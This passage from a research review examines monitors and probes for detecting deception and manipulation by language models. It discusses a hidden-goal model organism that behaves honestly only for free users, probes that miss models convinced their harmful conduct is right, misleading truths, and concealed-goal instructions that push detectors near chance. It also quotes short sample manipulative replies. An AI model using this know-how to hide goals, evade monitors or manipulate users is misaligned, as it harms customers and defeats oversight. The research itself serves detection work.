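Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One reason is that a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex that involves no belief about the sky. Another is that playing a character or coming under pressure may temporarily change what a model believes. In each case, a researcher could mislabel the model's answer as a lie, and then count a detector as wrong for correctly reporting no lie.

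They suggest checking beliefs in a model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did, but warn that this works only if the reasoning is transparent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by narrowing the target, as described earlier, to knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence of the truth, such as a tool result.
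2. The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove whatever put pressure on it.
3. The model learned the fact in training and could not have performed as well as it did without believing it.

The first kind avoids most of the objections, and FIBS relies mainly on it. If a log shows two failed tests and a capable model reports that every test passed, a researcher can call the statement false and assume that the model had the information without a theory of the model's goals.

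The other two kinds of evidence remain open to dispute. Removing pressure may change the belief along with the answer, which is the problem of shifting context again. Evidence from training is disputable because a reflex can produce the same performance as a belief, so it is hard to show that the belief was necessary. The model organisms depend on this third kind of evidence, so the matched-words results are uncertain for the same reason.

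The FIBS labeling rules never treat a false statement as truthful just because the speaker's role gives them a reason to deceive. A Werewolf player's bluff therefore counts as a falsehood, even though everyone at the table expects bluffing. The rule makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't establish that a model playing a werewolf is in the same internal state as one that lies to a user.

The bird-labs organism shows how a belief can depend on context. Its weights always contain the goal, but it doesn't act on the goal on the free tier, where Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest it "believes" it has no such goal. A developer who tested the model only as a free user would get honest denials from it and low scores from a working probe, and would not learn what the model does to enterprise customers.

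### Models that believe they are right

A lie detector can also miss a harmful model that is not hiding anything. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports an experiment with two models trained to give the same hostile replies. Only one model's training included reasoning that presented hostility as a way to protect people. Probes almost never detected that model, but they detected the other nearly every time.

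The experiment used a simple task and only two models, so it doesn't show how often training would produce such a model by accident. But a probe that responds to a conflict between what a model believes and what it says should produce this result. A model that believes its conduct is right has no such conflict when it defends that conduct, so the low score is correct under the definition of a knowing falsehood. To catch this model, a developer would need a separate monitor that looks for the harmful conduct.

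## Manipulation and misleading truths

A speaker can mislead by choosing a true statement. At a hearing in the American case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account. Anyone who took the reply as a full answer would conclude that he had not. Monitors that look for statements a model knows to be false are not designed to catch misleading truths.

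### Truth probes and misleading truths

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether three small open models could recognize misleading truths. For each of 97 questions, the models could choose an honest answer, a lie or a misleading truth. For the question of what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

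The models were instructed to deceive without lying, and a random choice would have picked the misleading truth a third of the time. Gemma 2 9B picked it for 52% of the questions, and for 76% after seeing two examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35% to 69%, while Mistral 7B reached only 16% and 23%. The models picked from a list under instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would compose such answers unprompted.

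Berger then trained probes on 6,217 true and false statements, presented either alone or after a question, and tested them on all three kinds of answer. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the probes flagged.

| Model | Probe reads | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer alone | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
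| Gemma 2 9B | Answer alone | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question and answer | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Answer alone | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Question and answer | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

Without the question, the probes caught significantly fewer misleading truths than lies for all three models, but they still caught surprisingly many. A sentence about African predators is misleading only when it answers a question about hippos, yet the probes flagged such sentences at least twice as often as honest answers. They must have responded to something else, perhaps unfamiliar facts or unusual wording. Berger wrote the misleading truths by hand, while many of the honest answers came from the same collection as the training data.

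When the question was included, detection of misleading truths rose by 16 to 26 percentage points and false alarms fell. Berger suggests that these probes may partly detect deceptiveness. They may also have learned to flag any answer other than the expected one. Testing them on irrelevant but harmless truths, such as the reply that hippos live in Africa, would help distinguish the two explanations.

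Berger also proposes training probes to read a model's representation of its listener's beliefs. A monitor could compare this with what the model represents as true, which would cover cases like Bronston's. The monitor would also have to establish that the reply caused the false belief, because the listener may already have been mistaken.

Language-model judges may have a similar weakness. When the judges that Velutharambath and colleagues tested mistook deceptive texts for honest ones, they most often cited an honest tone, emotional expression or consistency, all of which a misleading truth can have.

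### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is harder to detect because it may involve no false belief. A salesperson who makes a customer feel guilty for leaving may say nothing untrue and leave the customer with accurate beliefs about the product.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) discusses several accounts of what makes manipulation wrong. On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason by working outside their awareness, or counters it by stirring up emotions that conflict with their judgment. Another emphasizes that manipulation exploits weaknesses, such as the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Many philosophers also hold that manipulation must be hidden, though Michael Klenk argues that there are counterexamples. A relative who openly sulks until everyone gives in might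 be one.

A monitor would look for different things under each of these accounts. Whether a message bypassed someone's reason depends on what happened in that person's mind. A link between a person's weakness and a recommendation may be visible in the conversation, while a hidden goal may appear only in the system prompt or the model's activations.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. In their view, the process of manipulation is always harmful because it undermines a person's ability to decide, even if the advice is good. Fair argument doesn't undermine that ability, but it can still lead to a bad outcome, as when someone follows sound dietary advice and develops an eating disorder. A monitor trained to predict bad outcomes would therefore flag some fair arguments and miss manipulation that failed or led to a good choice.

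Suppose a company sells software for $12 a month or $96 a year and won't change either price for a month. A customer who expects to use it for at least a year asks which plan to choose. An assistant could give either of these replies:

- "The annual plan would save you $48 over the year. The price won't change this month, so you have time to compare other products."
- "Take the annual plan. This price could vanish at any moment, and you'll kick yourself if you miss it."

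Both replies give the same customer the same good recommendation, so a filter based on the subject or the conclusion can't distinguish between them. A filter for urgent language could, but it would also flag an honest warning that the price goes up tonight. The monitor has to compare the claimed deadline with the real one.

### Datasets of manipulative dialogue

Most public datasets on manipulation contain conversations between people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues for *MentalManip* and had three people judge whether each contained manipulation. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

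On the 2,915 dialogues where all three annotators agreed, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B was right 76.8% of the time. Flagging every dialogue would have scored about 69%, because that share of them was manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, scored only 65.7% and wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues. GPT models tended to mistake profanity and other general toxicity for manipulation. Fine-tuning Llama on datasets about toxic speech or mental health didn't solve the problem. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

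The researchers found some of the dialogues by searching for 175 phrases common in manipulation. Because they did this before labeling, harmless dialogues can contain the same phrases, which makes the phrases less useful as a shortcut for detecting manipulation. However, they split the dialogues between training and testing at random, so scenes from one film could appear in both.

Later datasets use other settings. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces a dataset of conversations among several people on reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos. The second paper also describes a courtroom dataset with 1,038 examples. Training a monitor on film dialogue and testing it on courtroom dialogue would be a demanding test of generalization. *CLAIM* (2025) points out that some earlier detection methods don't identify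 the main manipulator. A monitor for an AI assistant has to identify who is manipulating whom, or it could blame the assistant for a user's manipulation.

### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes to identify whether persuasion succeeded, the listener's personality, and whether the speaker appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. They used about 100 synthetic examples per class and trained the probes on Llama 3.2 3B's activations as it read the conversations.

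On another synthetic dataset, the probe for success reached an AUROC of 1 at the second-to-last turn, where the listener usually decided. On conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it was most accurate around the middle, where listeners tended to say whether they would donate. In one conversation, its score fell when the listener refused but rose again at "Have a nice day!", so it was partly detecting friendliness rather than persuasion.

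The strategy probe is closer to what a manipulation monitor needs, but its accuracy is hard to measure. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on the strategy labels (a kappa of 0.33), so Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probe's output with another language model's instead. The probe's categories also don't identify manipulation. An appeal to credibility may cite a real qualification or an invented one, and an appeal to emotion may be fair.

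### Experiments with real users

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured process and outcome separately. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. They prompted it to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other.

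A language-model judge looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, it found at least one in 30.3% of responses under the manipulative prompt and 8.8% under the other prompt. Yet the two prompts did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their policy views or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other people was associated with more. These correlations are not corrected for multiple comparisons and don't establish cause, but they suggest that a monitor trained to predict successful persuasion would detect manipulation poorly.

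Akbulut and colleagues validated the judge only on public policy, so they did not use it to compare rates of manipulation across topics. The effects on participants were strongest in finance and weakest in health.

The policy conversations could also provide training data, because both prompts covered the same policies. However, the labels should come from the individual responses rather than the prompts. Nearly 70% of the responses under the manipulative prompt contained none of the eight techniques, so a detector trained on prompt labels would learn to detect the instruction instead of the behavior, as some deception probes appear to have done.

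*CogManip* (2026) covers more strategies (15, with 1,000 scenarios) but uses simulated users and an AI judge. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative responses in synthetic conversations than in those with real participants, so rates from simulated users may be too high.

### A detector that faced most of the five checks

The detectors described so far have undergone few of the five checks for leakage. Jaipersaud and colleagues' move from synthetic to human conversations resembles a held-out-subject test, but it also changed the format. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for content much more closely in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, which studied customer-service assistants with a hidden instruction to promote one of two options.

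In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now."

The researchers built the dataset in four steps:

1. They asked a model for its recommendation 20 times without a goal, and kept the scenario only if it clearly favored one option.
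2. They made the other option the hidden goal.
3. They wrote two versions of the customer's message that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."
4. Two language models judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure.

This produced 619,600 replies from 15 models, covering 540 scenarios in 12 subjects. The customers disclosed distress, money problems, a lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. The detectors' main task was to separate replies that exploited the customer's situation from those that pushed the same option in other ways.

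A small fine-tuned language model that read the message and the reply had an average AUROC of 0.906. The best classifier based on word counts scored 0.696, and the best language-model judge without special training scored 0.666, though on a narrower set of replies. The table shows how the researchers' tests correspond to the five checks.

| Check | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out subject | Leave one of the 12 subjects out of training | 0.884, compared with 0.886 on familiar subjects |
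| Content-only baseline | Read only the customer's message | 0.500 |
| Swapped pairing | Not tested, because every scenario had equal numbers of both classes | – |
| Same-source control | Balance the classes within each model, and leave out a model family | 0.673, compared with 0.687 with the family included |
| Matched words | Keep the reply but reverse the customer's disclosure | 0.990 with the message and reply, 0.500 with the reply alone |

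The scores in the same-source row are low because those detectors were trained on far fewer replies, but leaving out a family made little difference. The baseline is 0.500 because the data is balanced, so subject matter can't explain the detector's success.

The matched-words test shows that the detector used the relation between message and reply, but the result is less impressive than it looks. The detector had trained on similar pairs, and the judges considered only 14.3% of the altered conversations natural. The detector could also succeed by checking whether the reply fits the disclosure. For instance, "since money is tight" can't exploit the situation of a customer who has just said money is no issue.

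Recommending a cheaper product to someone short of money can be good advice, so using a person's situation as a reason isn't always manipulative. Jiang and colleagues therefore call a reply manipulative only if a hidden goal caused it and the customer had disclosed a vulnerability. The detector's labels cover only part of this definition.

A separate detector judged whether a push came from a hidden goal. Its AUROC was 0.949 when the instruction stated the goal openly to the assistant. When the instruction also told the assistant to sound neutral and conceal the goal, the AUROC fell to 0.612 on the models used in training and 0.533 on others. Two human annotators did little better than chance, with accuracies of 56% and 66%. The AUROC for detecting exploitation stayed at about 0.90, so the method of influence was much easier to detect in these replies than the reason for it. Training the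 hidden-goal detector on several styles of instruction, including the concealed one, raised its AUROC on the other models from 0.533 to 0.843.

The exploitation detector did worse on unfamiliar vulnerabilities. Its AUROC was 0.730 when one of the four was left out of training, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four. The assistants used different tactics for each vulnerability. For example, they often offered emotional relief to distressed customers and described costs as savings or investments to those short of money. A detector may learn these tactics without learning what they have in common, much as lie detectors can fail on new kinds of lie.

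The detector also missed 28.6% of the exploitative replies to customers with money problems, compared with 10.4% for customers who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies often use the same words. In a more realistic sample, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, a detector searching all replies caught about two-thirds of them, and about a third of its alerts were false.

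### Varying only the means of influence

A stricter test would keep the customer, recommendation and model the same and change only how the assistant tries to persuade. One pair of replies could come from the software example, with both recommending the annual plan but making different claims about the deadline.

| | Reply: "Choose the annual plan today, because the price goes up tonight." | Reply: "Choose the annual plan, but take your time, because the price isn't changing." |
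|---|---|---|
| The price goes up tonight | Fair | Manipulative |
| The price won't change this month | Manipulative | Fair |

Each reply is fair in one case and manipulative in the other, so a monitor cannot infer the label from urgent wording or the recommendation. However, every manipulative reply contains a false claim, so a lie detector could pass this test.

A second set would need replies that contain only true statements. If the customer says they are too anxious to think clearly, a manipulative reply might be, "If you sign up for the annual plan now, you can stop worrying about this." A fair reply might be, "I'm sorry you're feeling anxious. The annual plan costs less over a year, but you can decide tomorrow." Both mention the anxiety, so a detector can't tell them apart by flagging sympathy.

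The developer would repeat these sets across subjects and recommend the monthly plan in some of them. Leaving one tactic, such as flattery, entirely out of training would test whether the monitor had learned more than a list of tactics. Human raters could judge the two replies side by side, which might be easier than judging each alone. In Jiang and colleagues' study, annotators agreed less about exploitation (a kappa of 0.69) than about whether a reply pushed an option (0.90).

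This design tests how a model influences people but not what it is trying to achieve. To test for a hidden goal, a developer could again compare the model organism bird-labs with a model that lacks its goal, this time in cases where both give the same recommendation. The monitor would need the persuading model's activations, which none of the detectors in these studies used.
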